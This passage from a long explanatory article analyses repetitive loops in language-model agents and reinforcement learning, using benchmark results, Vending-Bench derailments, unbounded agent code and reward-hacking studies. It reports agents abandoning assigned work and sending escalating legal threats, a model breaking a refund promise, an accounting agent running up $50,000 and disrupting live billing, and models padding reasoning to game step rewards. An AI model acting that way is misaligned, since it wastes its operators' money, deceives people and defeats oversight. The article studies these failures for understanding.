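| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on its own pairs | 12.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on Qwen3-8B's pairs | 9.3% | 44.3% |
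| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own pairs | 12.9% | 44.8% |

The trained Qwen3-8B took 4.67 steps per task instead of 15.00. An agent can always avoid loops by doing less, and Chen and colleagues derive a limit for this trade-off. If every action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, and the agent makes at most ε repeats per task on average, then

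average number of actions after compression ≤ ε / δ.

With δ = 10 percent and ε = 0.5, the agent can take only five actions on average. In the extreme case, a version with a higher learning rate looped in 0.7 percent of runs, but it took 1.60 steps per task and solved 19.3 percent of tasks. The standard version also had shorter runs, but they don't fully explain why it looped less, because the share of looping actions between the sixth and tenth steps fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent.

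### Cause or symptom?

Most of Qwen3-8B's loops look like a symptom of its failures rather than the main cause, because removing nearly all of them did not noticeably raise its success rate. Chen and colleagues checked what the trained model did at 250 points where the untrained model had looped. It repeated the call in 6.0 percent of cases, down from 15.6 percent, and submitted a final answer in 24.0 percent, up from 3.6 percent. It took the recorded exit no more often than the untrained model did.

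On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, it took 2.7 steps and was right 30.1 percent of the time. The untrained model was right equally often but took 13.0 steps, and many of the extra steps were repeats. Training saved time and computation, but it also replaced some loops with quick wrong answers, which are harder to notice.

The larger models each gained about seven percentage points, recovering most of what they had lost to compression. Their loops may well have used up turns that could have gone toward solving the task. However, the training may also have improved their choice of actions in other ways. The table suggests that it did, because Qwen3-14B looped even less when trained on Qwen3-8B's pairs but solved no more tasks than before. Conversely, Qwen3-8B solved more tasks after training only on pairs from other environments, although it looped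 almost as often. Some of these results come from a single run of 300 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

In other environments, reducing loops did not clearly raise success rates. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of pairs cut the share of AppWorld runs with loops from 73.7 to 40.9 percent, but the success rate also fell, from 7.0 to 5.8 percent. On 830 web research questions, the loop rate fell from 22.4 to 1.2 percent and accuracy stayed the same.

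The blocker comes closest to a direct test, because it leaves the model unchanged and prevents most repeats from running. Success stayed at about 25 percent. But each refused call still used up a turn, and the blocker may have returned outdated results when repeating a call made sense. A better test would discard only useless repeats, let the model choose again without using up a turn, and include the larger models.

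### A mechanical puzzle and misleading observations

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) studied loops in agents solving a puzzle called a lockbox. The lockbox has four movable parts, each with two positions, and some positions block other parts. The agent must work out these dependencies by trial and error and move a target part within 20 steps. In a physical version with a robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 80 percent of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. It solved the puzzle faster with the images, even though it misread the outcome of about a fifth of its actions.

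Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings helped. In a simulated version, they gave GPT-4o exact descriptions but reversed the reported outcome of an action with a fixed probability. Without false reports, the model solved 23.3 percent of trials. When 40 percent of the reports were false, it solved about two thirds, or 2.85 times as many. At higher rates, its success declined.

A loop is counted when a series of at least three actions occurs twice in a trial. About 80 percent of the trials without false reports contained one, and the rate was about 26 percent lower when 40 percent of reports were false. Across the experiment, the correlation between loops and success was −0.69. The suggested explanation is that a failed attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same thing again and has no new reason to try another part. A false report makes the situation look different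 and may interrupt the series.

Because the researchers controlled the false reports, the experiment shows that these reports improved success, but it doesn't show that they did so by reducing loops. With only four parts, repeated series also arise by chance. An agent that picked a part at random for 20 steps would repeat some series of three in roughly 80 percent of trials, the same rate as GPT-4o without false reports. Success also ends a trial early, which leaves less time for repeats, so fewer loops could be a result of success as well as a cause. Comparing trials only up to the same step, before any of them has ended, would remove this effect.

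## Long-running agents without an effective stopping rule

The lockbox agent had only 20 steps, so even a loop it could not escape ended quickly. An agent that runs a business or processes a company's records may work for hours or days, so a loop can continue until the money runs out or the surrounding program stops it.

### A vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests nine language models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers through web searches, orders by email and sets prices. A second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent sees the last 30,000 tokens of its history and can save notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes 5 to 10 hours of real time, and ends early if the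 agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Claude sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that derailed.

Most derailments began with the same small mistake of trying to stock the machine too early. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning. The goods could arrive later in the day, so the agent got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for a more serious one.

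In its shortest run, Sonnet contacted a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet reported a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. Although the goods were in storage, it emailed the supplier every day, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order that had cost $272.50.

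A detector that checks for identical calls can miss a long-running loop like Haiku's emails. The agent repeats the same kind of action for the same mistaken reason, but each message is angrier than the last. The behavior resembles a runaway process more than a cycle, although the business hardly changes.

### What the surrounding program contributed

When a model replied without using a tool, the program sent a fixed sentence: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." After the FBI report, Sonnet wrote that the business was dead and that it would not continue. The program sent the same sentence again, and the exchange continued for almost 700 messages, until Sonnet's replies were empty.

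Only tool calls advance the clock, so nothing in the simulated world could change during this exchange. Sonnet reported having $476 left, which is $500 minus 12 daily fees of $2 and matches its lowest final net worth in the five runs. The business had apparently reached a fixed point while the conversation continued. Sonnet was wrong to give up, but it had decided to stop, and the program gave it no way to do so. Even a model that had correctly recognized an impossible task would have produced much the same record.

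The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini failed differently. The model wrote that it was using the right tool to advance to the next day, but in ordinary text instead of the format that triggers the tool. The program replied with an instruction to use its tools, and the model wrote the same sentence again. This continued for about 1,300 messages. The reply didn't mention the format, so o3-mini had little indication of what was wrong. At roughly 35 tokens per exchange, these attempts would have filled more than 20,000 of the 30,000 tokens in its context window. Self-reinforcement may well have helped sustain the wrong format, though nobody tested this by clearing the context.

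One run recovered without help. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, and several hundred messages later it was begging the program for something else to do. It then began to write a story about itself, in which the agent listlessly checks its inbox. While writing, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and resumed sales. The information it needed had been available all along, and a chance change of style led the model to look at it.

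### Did a full context cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents failed because their context had filled up. They compared the average day on which each model's sales stopped with the average day on which its history reached the 30,000-token limit:

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Context full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
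| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length alone can't explain the breakdowns. But removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to about 0.81. This doesn't prove that input length alone explains the breakdowns, since eight averages are very little data, and an agent that does less each day will take longer both to fill its context and to ruin its business.

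Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its context was full, so a full context can't have been the cause. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context filled. But for seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context had filled and the program had begun to drop the oldest messages, so lost information may have contributed to some failures even if the length of the input did not.

GPT-4o mini performed worse with a 60,000-token context than with 30,000 or 10,000 tokens, although this comparison also used only five runs per setting.

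Agents playing Pokémon had similar trouble in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days in one cave during a public run of Pokémon Red. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a run of Pokémon Blue in which the agent tended to repeat actions from its history, instead of making new plans, once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. This seems to conflict with the experiments on Qwen3-8B, where a record of a tool call made the agent less likely to repeat it. The amount of history may explain the difference. An agent may see from one recent result that repeating a call is pointless, but copy the pattern when its context holds thousands of old actions.

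The same Gemini agent spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a guard. The tea exists only in a later remake of the game, so the agent could not have found it.

### Newer models on the harder test

These results are from 2025, and later models do much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since published Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, as Epoch AI explains, and scores an agent by its bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a later version with competing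 machines, but that test is too different for the figures to be comparable.

Balances this large would be hard to reach if most runs stalled in the first months. An occasional run could still have stalled, because an average can stay high despite one bad run in five. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

Some of the remaining problems are different. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay it, reasoning that every dollar matters. It was pursuing its assigned goal effectively by breaking a promise, whereas Haiku was wasting its money on threats.

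### A limit in the right place

Vending-Bench stops every run at 2,000 messages. Many programs people use have no such limit, or have one that doesn't apply to the loop that needs it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failures infinite agentic loops, in which a feedback path can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition.

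A bound is a fixed limit on the number of rounds, the time or the money a run may use. It covers a feedback path if it limits the step that starts another round, or a larger part of the program that contains the whole path. For example, suppose one agent writes a report and another sends it back until it is good enough. If the writer may make at most 10 model calls per draft but the number of drafts is unlimited, the total number of calls is unlimited too. If the program also allows at most 5 drafts, the writer can make no more than 50 calls.

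A possible exit is not the same as a bound. Most loops that Hou and colleagues examined do end if the model eventually gives the right kind of answer. Their main example comes from bisheng, a public software project, in code that connects an agent to Moonshot's models:

1. The program sends the message history to the model.
2. It reads the model's reply and the reason the reply ended.
3. If the model requested a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the history.
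4. If the model requested any other tool, the program stops going through the list of requests.
5. If the reply ended because the model requested a tool, the program returns to step 1.

The stop in step 4 ends only the inner loop over the requests. The outer loop continues as long as the model's output includes tool requests. Web searches add to the history each round, but if the first request is for another tool, the program adds nothing and sends the model exactly the same text again. A deterministic model would then produce the same request forever, which is one of the few cases in which an agent's loop exactly matches the proof for greedy decoders.

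The growing history also makes long loops disproportionately expensive. If each round adds m tokens and the model reads the whole history every time, the total it reads in n rounds is

m × n(n + 1)/2.

If each round adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history every time, it processes about 5 million tokens over 100 rounds and about 500 million over 1,000. Ten times as many rounds therefore cost about a hundred times as much, although providers often charge less for text the model has recently read.

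### Sixty-eight loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, that searches an agent's source code for such paths without running it. They applied it to 6,549 public Python projects, and it flagged 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and researchers read the code and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

| Kind of loop | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
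| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Delegation or evaluation by another agent | 5 |

One of the 47 projects is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and prompts the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The Vending-Bench program did nearly the same thing, but it had an overall cap. Another project, LiteRAG, requests a plan repeatedly until it can read the reply. It discards the error message each time, so the next attempt starts with no information about what was wrong with the last one.

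The 47 projects are only 0.7 percent of the total, but this is a minimum. Two other methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, and Hou and colleagues ran those methods only on the 264 projects with candidates, not on the other 6,300 or so. "Confirmed" means that the code permits an endless loop, not that anyone has seen the agent run endlessly. In many of these projects, the model may nearly always stop after a few rounds.

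In all six false alarms, the loop had an effective bound that was hard to find in the code, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations. IAL-Scan also has trouble when a program stops because of something outside it, or because another model judges the wording of a reply. A more basic limit is that source code doesn't show whether an agent is making progress, and Hou and colleagues exclude loops that can be detected only from the meaning of the actions. Haiku's daily threats would not count as an infinite agentic loop, because a 2,000-message cap applied. A bound limits how much a stuck agent can spend, but it doesn't get the agent unstuck before it reaches the limit.

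### An accounting agent and a $50,000 bill

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on AI risks in companies by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case behind that headline. Churchill's company runs agents and argues for the kind of spending limit it uses, but he says he added no figures to the reported ones.

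A financial company had an agent that corrected discrepancies in its accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where data should have been, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It could also write directly to the billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

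These figures come to more than four calls a second at about $3.33 each. A single model making one attempt at a time would rarely be that fast, so the agent probably started many calls in parallel, or each attempt triggered several others. If so, the program was increasing the number of repeated calls as well as failing to stop them.

An ordinary spending alert might not have helped. InfoQ (2026) reports that on Amazon's cloud service, a model call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. At $50,000 an hour, a day's delay would allow $1.2 million in charges. Churchill recommends checking a limit before each paid call instead. A cap of 200 calls would have kept the cost to about $670. He also suggests letting the agent only propose corrections, so that a failed attempt can't affect live accounts.

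A program can also slow down retries, commonly by doubling the wait after each failure. If the first wait is one second, the program makes only 12 attempts in the first hour, and a temporary fault still has time to clear.

### Faithful pursuit, or lost control?

Churchill argues that the accounting agent did exactly what its developers built it to do. On this view, it kept working on its assigned task, and nobody had told it when to stop.

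But a task normally comes with limits that nobody spells out, since no company would pay $50,000 to correct one ordinary ledger entry. A rough calculation shows how far the agent went beyond any sensible limit. Another attempt is worthwhile only if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the attempt. Laplace's rule, applied to an unbroken series of n failures, puts p at 1/(n + 2). If the correction is worth $100 and each attempt costs $3.33, the agent should give up after 28 failures, having spent about $93. After 15,000 failures, the correction would have to be worth about $50,000 to justify even one more attempt. This treats every call as a separate attempt, which is probably too simple, but allowing ten calls per attempt would not rescue the agent's decision.

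Control engineers call a related problem windup. The oven controller that removes a lasting error adds up past shortfalls and turns up the heat accordingly. With the earlier target of 700 °C, the oven stays 75 degrees short, so the sum grows by 75 every minute. When the target returns to 225 °C, the heater stays on for a long time because the accumulated sum has to fall first. The usual remedy is to stop adding when the heater is already at full power. Haiku's emails resemble this because its grievance and its demand grew with each day of fees, and by the end the size of the demand had little to do with the missing order.

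In some of these cases the goal was out of reach, while in others the agent only acted as if it were. Gemini's cup of tea did not exist in its version of the game, and the accounting agent may have been unable to repair the record with the tool it had. In Vending-Bench, the goal was within reach throughout, and the agents failed because they didn't check again whether the goods had arrived. Haiku persisted in seeking the refund but had abandoned its assigned task of making money from a vending machine, and Sonnet refused to go on at all, so neither was faithfully pursuing its goal. o3-mini described the correct next action hundreds of times without carrying it out, which is a failure of execution whatever its goal was.

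The accounting agent is the hardest to classify, because nobody has published a record of what it tried. A test could settle the question for a similar agent by giving it a tool for handing a record to a person, showing it the running cost and capping the number of formatting calls. If it hands over the record, it lacked only a way to stop. If it tries to get around the cap, for instance by writing to the database directly, it is pursuing the correction regardless of the cost and the cap. If it keeps proposing the formatting call that the program now refuses, as Qwen3-8B did when the researchers blocked its repeated calls, it has lost control of the task, even though the cap protects the budget.

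## Loops that earn reward

The accounting agent spent about $50,000 on attempts that achieved nothing. A boat in a video game circled just as persistently, but scored points on every lap. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

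The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

This circle is probably closer to a true limit cycle than most text loops are. The game doesn't accumulate a transcript of earlier laps, and the agent must usually have returned to its circle after a collision, or it could not have kept scoring. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong thing from a sensible reward, the boat agent learned what its reward encouraged, and the fault was in the reward.

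### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance, so they also rewarded it for getting closer, a technique called reward shaping. They did not penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, which the reward function "actually rewarded" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

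Suppose the goal is 1,000 meters away and each meter of approach earns one point, with no penalty for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a 30-meter radius takes the bicycle 60 meters closer to the goal and 60 meters back, so it earns 60 points and ends where it started. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, so circling has earned more after 17 laps.

Riding straight earns points faster, though, at one per meter compared with about a third of a point per meter on the circle. An agent that discounts later points heavily enough should therefore ride straight, if it can. Perhaps circling was only the best riding the agent had learned so far. A steady turn may also be an easy way to keep a bicycle upright.

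### What a loop is worth

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A reward that arrives after t steps counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A loop that pays r points every k steps forever is then worth

r × (γ^k + γ^(2k) + γ^(3k) + …) = r × γ^k / (1 − γ^k).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and one point every five steps, the loop's discounted return is 0.951/0.049, or about 19.4 points. If crossing the finish line gives 10 points and ends the game, an agent that maximizes its reward should never cross it, because the comparison is the same after every lap.

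| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9.4 | Finish for 10 points |
| 0.99 | 19.4 | Keep circling |
| 0.999 | 199.4 | Keep circling |

This problem gets worse as the discount factor γ rises, because the agent gives more weight to future reward. According to *Reasoning without Regret* (2025), finishing is better than looping only if the reward given at every step is less than (1 − γ) times the value of reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 10 points, the limit is 0.1 points per step, but the loop in the example gives an average of 0.2.

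### Bonuses that cancel on a round trip

Keeping the bonuses small is one solution. Ng, Harada and Russell found another in 1999, which works for bonuses of any size. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

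[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last state's term also disappears if the agent continues forever or the task ends in a state with zero potential. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Since every way of behaving earns the same total bonus, the best behavior under the original reward is still the best.

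For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a lap then earns 60 points on the way in and loses 60 on the way out. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still earns a bonus but has no advantage over riding to the goal. A bicycle standing still 100 meters from the goal gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point at every step. If it stands there forever, its discounted total is 100 points, exactly what it would earn by riding to the goal.

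The same correction would work for the boat's targets if the agent lost a point whenever a target reappeared. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy from finishing to circling. But OpenAI reports that the game did not reward progress around the course. The theorem guarantees only that the correction preserves what the original reward favors, so if that reward contains nothing for finishing, canceling the target points leaves every route equally good. Someone would still have to add a reward for winning the race.

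### Was the boat pursuing points?

OpenAI's evidence for this is good. The agent scored higher by circling than by finishing the course normally, and it circled skillfully, which required timing its turns and recovering from crashes. If the points kept it circling, changing the reward should also change its behavior, but OpenAI doesn't report testing this. It suggests remedies, such as learning from human demonstrations or adding a little human feedback, but gives no results for them.

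Researchers could change the reward in two ways. They could train a new boat that earns points only for finishing. If it finished, this would show that the reward shapes what the boat learns. Or they could stop awarding points for the targets after training and watch the existing boat. A trained game-playing network usually chooses its moves from what is on the screen and doesn't receive the training reward as an input, so the boat might well keep circling without scoring. In that case, the loop would be a skilled habit that training reinforced because it earned points, and the network would not be choosing moves by calculating the points they would earn.

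Another test would be to end the race after a fixed number of steps and give a bonus for finishing. An agent planning to maximize points would then circle until it had just enough time left to finish.

### Models paid for every step

Language models can also earn reward by repeating themselves. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only a correct final answer, but a process reward model scores each reasoning step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with both kinds of reward. The model became less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions grew much longer.

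One problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 each without solving anything. It then added steps such as "Step nothing", which still scored 0.13. The whole answer earned 146.42 points, while a correct final answer was worth 1.

To check that the scoring caused the repetition, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand, either repeating a step from the middle or adding nonsense steps at the end. The process reward model gave the padded solutions much higher totals. This is strong evidence that the reward favored repetition, because the padding did not come from a model whose training might have gone wrong.

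Two corrections made training more stable. One subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and one that scores 0.13 loses 0.77, so extra steps can't raise the total reward. The other uses the difference between the scores of neighboring steps as the reward, so most of the terms cancel in the total, much as they do with a potential.

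Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Linking Process to Outcome*. Under two existing kinds of step reward, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the text became almost entirely repetitive. Under their own reward, the model did not fall into this repetition, and it solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.3 percent), compared with 3 (10.0 percent) and 4 (13.3 percent) under the other two.

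Their reward for step t is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t)),

where h(t) is the estimated probability that the reasoning goes wrong at this step, given that it was right until then. The logarithm is never positive, so another step can at best cost nothing. Zhang and colleagues derive this formula from the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, but the theorem's guarantee isn't what protects the model here. They had no other reward whose best strategy needed preserving, and their last state does not have zero potential. After the cancellation, the total is simply the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. A model might still find text that fools this estimate, but it gains nothing by adding steps.

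The form of the exploit also depends on the details of the reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up step rewards led a model to write thinking steps and avoid solving the problem. When the calculation instead disadvantaged answers with many steps, the model learned to write a single very long step.

Rewards for length can have a similar effect. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, so that a model would think longer when it was likely to fail. Among correct answers, they rewarded shorter ones more. After enough training, the model repeated itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions, where longer answers reduced the penalty. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches. Penalizing repeated tokens reduced the repetition,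 though this changed the reward only during training.

A length reward doesn't always lead to lasting repetition. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded for the format and length of its answers often repeated itself at first, mostly by writing one answer box after another. This stopped after 15 training steps and did not return.

### Cases from 2026

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an example in which researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching the points that people had made. At first they measured only how many of the human points it covered, and the model wrote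 far too many critiques. They then switched to F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's own points match. Late in training, the model began to write the same critique over and over, and its reward for matching rose while its reward for the final judgment fell.

A model can raise such a score by repeating itself if the judge counts every copy as a match. Suppose one of five critiques matches a human point. Writing that critique five more times raises the share of matching critiques from 1 in 5 to 6 in 10. To prevent this, the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

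The evidence from story writing is weaker. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a repetition score of 11.51 before training. Training it on a judge's ratings against a list of criteria raised the score to 13.58, while a method that compared stories lowered it to 7.52. The reward evidently influences repetition, but this increase is far from an endless loop.

A reward should sometimes encourage longer text. *Cliff* (2026), which rewards reasoning up to the first mistake, works out when extending the valid part of a wrong answer can't increase its reward. It points out that the extension is a problem only if it consists of padding or repetition. The formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful reasoning, so that distinction depends on the judge.

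### The same phrase in every episode

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of repetition in agents trained on several small games. In one game, the agent chooses between two options named Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives 0.15 points, while Dragon gives 1 point a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.25. The prompt includes an instruction to think about what the names might suggest before choosing.

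Before training, the model wrote varied ideas, for instance that dragons stand for strength and phoenixes for speed. After 150 training steps, it wrote almost the same sentence every time, which was that its initial intention was to pick Dragon, so it would pick Dragon. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap".

The phrase repeats from one episode to the next, not within a single text. Each episode starts with a fresh context, so earlier copies can't influence the model as they do in a repetition loop. The feedback instead comes from training, which makes a phrase more probable when it comes before a reward, so the phrase appears more often in the next round of training data. Since the model settles on one phrase, the result is also closer to a fixed point than to a cycle.

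The model still had control of its task in this game, because Dragon is always the better choice. Apart from a small penalty for the wrong format, the reward depended only on the choice, so a fixed phrase ending in Dragon earned as much as a careful argument with the same ending. In the ordinary version of the game, the average reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 training steps. It stayed longer, at about 31 tokens, in a version where the payoffs contradicted what the names suggest. The amount of reasoning that remained therefore seems to depend on how much the task requires.

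### Did the reward favor the template?

Reward often fell as the text became more uniform, which suggests that it did not favor repetition. With one common training algorithm, agents playing FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, began to earn nearly identical rewards around step 40, when their performance was near its best. Their average reward collapsed around step 90. In the Dragon game, average reward peaked around step 120, and around step 170 the updates to the model suddenly became very large, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of irreversible collapse.

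They also delayed or prevented the collapse, without changing the payoff, by training only on the starting situations whose reward varied most between attempts. Keeping 75 percent of the attempts extended stable training on FrozenLake from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50 percent prevented the collapse.

Variation matters because this kind of training works by comparing attempts at the same puzzle. If 16 attempts all earn the same reward, none is better than average, and the reward doesn't show what to change. The regularization terms in the training objective still apply, keeping the model close to its original version and its output varied, whatever the puzzle is.

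Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by largely the same team, argue that these terms take over when the reward carries little information. The model then writes text that varies from one attempt to the next but has little to do with the puzzle. They call this template collapse. The usual measure of variety, entropy, misses it, because

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Here H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is its variety for a given puzzle, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the puzzle. I(X; Z) can fall to zero while the model still produces many different texts. To estimate it, the researchers check whether they can match a piece of reasoning to its puzzle. With 64 puzzles, they would be right 1.6 percent of the time if the reasoning ignored the puzzle.

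In the most direct test, they trained four copies of a model on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. Each copy learned from a different quarter of the puzzles, ranked by how much the reward varied:

| Variation in reward | Puzzles solved | Dependence of reasoning on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
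| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 |

All four runs used the same reward, so a reward that favors templates cannot explain the difference. Puzzles whose reward varies are also neither too hard nor too easy for the model, which could make them better training material for other reasons.

The role of the regularization terms is less certain. Varying their strength changed the variety of the text much more than its dependence on the puzzle. If the terms were erasing that dependence, weakening them should restore it. The lack of information in the reward may be enough to explain the templates, since nothing then keeps the reasoning tied to the puzzle.

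Another result also suggests that the reward was largely unaffected by the reasoning. When training kept every puzzle but used only the best and worst attempts at each, the share of puzzles solved rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while the measure of how much the agent's stated reasoning depended on the puzzle fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The process reward models rewarded extra steps, so padding could increase the reward. RAGEN's rewards were based on the result and didn't constrain the wording, which could therefore settle into a template. The later collapse lowered the reward itself.

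## Comparing the cases: lost control or another objective

The boat's laps earned points, while the agents in the Dragon game settled on a fixed phrase that their reward did not favor. Repetition alone therefore reveals little about what a system is pursuing, if it is pursuing anything. The cases also differ in what they carry from one round to the next and in what ends them:

| Case | Carried forward | What feeds back | How exact the cycle is | What ends it | Best reading |
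|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The text so far | Each new token | Word for word, in a growing context | Random sampling, if it acts early; deleting the stored repeats | No sign of an aim |
| Reasoning on mathematics | The chain of thought | Restated facts and repeated mistakes | Loose at first, then word for word | A higher temperature, or a better model taking over early | Lost control |
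| Repeated paraphrasing | Only the latest version | The whole output | Nearly exact, period of two | A different instruction | Neither: the model does as asked |
| Two models talking | The whole transcript | Each reply | A shared theme, occasionally exact | Permission to leave | Neither: there is no task |
| Seahorse emoji | The failed attempts | Each wrong emoji | Loose, with changing animals | Giving up the target | Right objective, out of reach |
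| Answer thrashing | The failed corrections | Each wrong answer | The same wrong answer each time | The model usually recovers | Lost control, through a trained response |
| Repeated tool calls | The history or a summary | Calls and their results | Same call, same result | A different action, in many runs | Lost control |
| Long-running agents | Recent history, notes and the outside world | Errors and stock replies | Loose, sometimes escalating | A limit on turns or money | Mostly lost control |
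| Boat race | The state of the game | The boat's position after each lap | Close to a true limit cycle | Perhaps retraining with a different reward | Another objective |
| Rewards for each step | The solution so far | High-scoring steps, through training | Repeated or empty steps | A corrected reward | Another objective |

How regular a loop is turns out to be a poor guide to its cause. Greedy text and the boat's laps are both very regular, yet the text shows no sign of an aim and the boat shows several. Four questions help more:

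1. If something blocks the loop, does the system reach the same result by another route?
2. Does a reward or a learned preference favor the loop over the alternatives the system has?
3. Does the system's skill survive inside the loop?
4. Does a change in noise or memory end the loop, although nothing about the incentives has changed?

A system pursuing another objective should find a way around an obstacle, gain something from the loop, stay skillful and continue despite some noise. Researchers have looked for each of these signs in at least one loop, but apparently never for all four in the same loop.

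### Blocking the loop

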